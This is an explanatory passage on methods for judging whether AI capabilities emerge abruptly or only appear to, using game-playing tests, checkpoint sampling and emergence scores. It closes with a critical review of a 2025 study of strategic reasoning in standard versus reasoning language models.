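One check, based on the table, is to test the model against opponents of graded strength. If the model is improving steadily, its win rate will rise first against weak opponents and later against strong ones. A real break should change its win rate against all of them at the same checkpoint, except those it already beats nearly every time or still has almost no chance of beating.

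Researchers should also score individual moves, using a solver on fixed positions where possible. The average loss per move is a better measure than the number of correct moves because it also reflects improvement from terrible moves to merely bad ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends such continuous scores, varied prompts, and separating easy tasks from hard ones.

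The next step is to test many checkpoints, because a few may not distinguish a gradual climb from a sudden jump. For example, SPIRAL's win rates against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite at steps 16, 128 and 384 could fit either a gradual climb or a jump between two of those steps. If a jump appears between two checkpoints, the team should save and test more checkpoints from that part of training.

Each checkpoint also needs enough games. With 100 games at each of 20 checkpoints, luck will make the largest rise between neighbouring checkpoints about 13 points on average, even if the model's true win rate stays at 50%.

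Schaeffer and colleagues use an "emergence score" to look for possible jumps. For a rising curve, the score is the total rise divided by the median step between neighbouring points. If accuracy per move rises from 80% to 98% in nine equal steps, the emergence score for accuracy is 9. The score for getting all 20 moves right is about 15, although the model's underlying improvement is the same. A high score is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show what caused the jump.

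A better test is to fit a smooth curve to the model's rating over time, then fit a second curve that may also jump at one checkpoint. The second curve will always fit at least as well, because the size of its jump can be zero. To allow for this, researchers can simulate many sets of results from the smooth curve, with the same number of games, and fit both curves to each set. If adding a jump rarely improves the fit to the simulated results as much as it does for the real ones, the smooth curve is probably wrong.

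### What a real break would look like

Suppose a model blocks its opponent's threats in 10% of tic-tac-toe positions at one checkpoint and 90% at the next, only a few training steps later. If it still blocks them with new prompts and against every opponent, it has probably learned something specific in that short time. Repeating the training with other seeds would show whether the jump is typical, but a jump in one run can be real even if it never happens in the others.

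An abrupt change in several continuous measures at once is stronger evidence of emergence than a jump in one. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) makes this argument about a small model whose output changed abruptly in word length, vocabulary and other statistics at the same point in training.

The best evidence also identifies what caused the jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a 2022 experiment by Olsson and colleagues on how models learn to use earlier text. The researchers measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This advantage grew abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, just as the model formed "induction heads", components that find an earlier copy of the current text and predict that the same thing will follow. When the researchers changed the model's design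 so that induction heads could form more easily, the jump came earlier, and even one-layer models, which normally don't learn this skill, acquired it.

However, a model's behaviour can change suddenly without a sudden change inside the model. In some small networks trained on arithmetic, accuracy on new problems stays near chance long after the network has learned its training problems, then rises sharply. Researchers who looked inside these networks found that the general solution had been developing gradually all along. Nearly all such findings come from analysis done after training, so they don't yet give developers a reliable warning.

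### Why smooth improvement can still matter

An ability can matter even if its sudden jump came from the scoring. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that a continuous curve can still cross a meaningful baseline, such as the score needed to do a task at all. A poker program that gradually goes from losing one chip per hundred hands to winning one has improved only slightly, but its owner can now make money with it. Similarly, the player who goes from 95% to 99% accuracy wins the 20-move game more than twice as often.

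The shape of the curve matters mainly for prediction. If accuracy per move rises smoothly, developers may be able to predict a jump in win rate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes another method, in which researchers fine-tune small models on a task so that the ability appears earlier. They measured how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning and used the result to predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

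### Did strategic reasoning emerge in reasoning models?

Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, compare three standard models with three reasoning models, which have had extra reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. They call strategic reasoning an emergent capability that was "virtually absent in standard LLMs", and describe its arrival as the sharpest transition in this ability so far.

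Their main test was the beauty contest game. Eleven players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to choose at random, averaging 50, should choose about 33. A player who expects everyone to reason that way should choose about 22, and further steps of this reasoning lead towards 0, the equilibrium. Each model answered 100 times, and Kader and Lee estimated the average number of reasoning steps behind its answers.

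They also tested a version with a multiplier of 4/3, where the equilibrium is 100, and two other games. In the guessing game, two players each aim for their own multiple of the other's guess. In the money request game, two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other also receives a bonus of 20. The table gives the estimated number of steps.

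| Player | Beauty contest, 2/3 | Beauty contest, 4/3 | Guessing game | Money request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.00 | Not tested | 0.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.00 | Not tested | 0.00 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 4.42 | 0.95 | 2.84 | 1.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking (reasoning) | 4.00 | 0.00 | 1.94 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 2.46 | 0.00 | 1.51 | 1.00 |
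| People | 0.00 | 0.36 | 1.78 | 3.14 |

GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash were left out of the guessing game because they almost always failed to give the best reply even when told the other player's guess. This failure is good evidence that they differ from the reasoning models. In the standard beauty contest, each company's reasoning model also did better than its standard model. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *LLM Strategic Reasoning* that reasoning models had the greatest depth of reasoning among 22 models, though longer reasoning didn't consistently produce better decisions.

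But none of this shows an abrupt change, because there is no series of model sizes or checkpoints along which a jump could appear. The two kinds of model also overlap. In the standard beauty contest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reasoned more deeply than Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and GPT-4 nearly matched it. In the money request game, GPT-4 was ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking. The objection about harsh scoring has little force here, because the number of steps is a continuous measure. The six models also differ in age, developer and training data, so reasoning training may not explain the whole gap.

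The number of steps is also an uncertain measure. The 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 4 in the standard beauty contest runs from 0 to 4.23. The models' near-total failure with a multiplier of 4/3 suggests that they relied partly on familiarity with the usual version. Kader and Lee offer a similar explanation.

The models played ten rounds of the standard version against copies of themselves, learning the target after each round, and all but Gemini 1.5 Flash ended close to the equilibrium. Kader and Lee take this as a sign that standard models can learn to reason more deeply. However, players who start at an average of 50 and then repeat the last target would reach about 1.3 by the tenth round without reasoning about the other players.

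Kader and Lee accept that later standard models can reason strategically, perhaps because they learned from the output of reasoning models. This makes a fixed boundary between standard and reasoning models even less likely. To find out whether the ability appears abruptly, researchers would need to give one standard model reasoning training with several seeds and test it on these games at many checkpoints.
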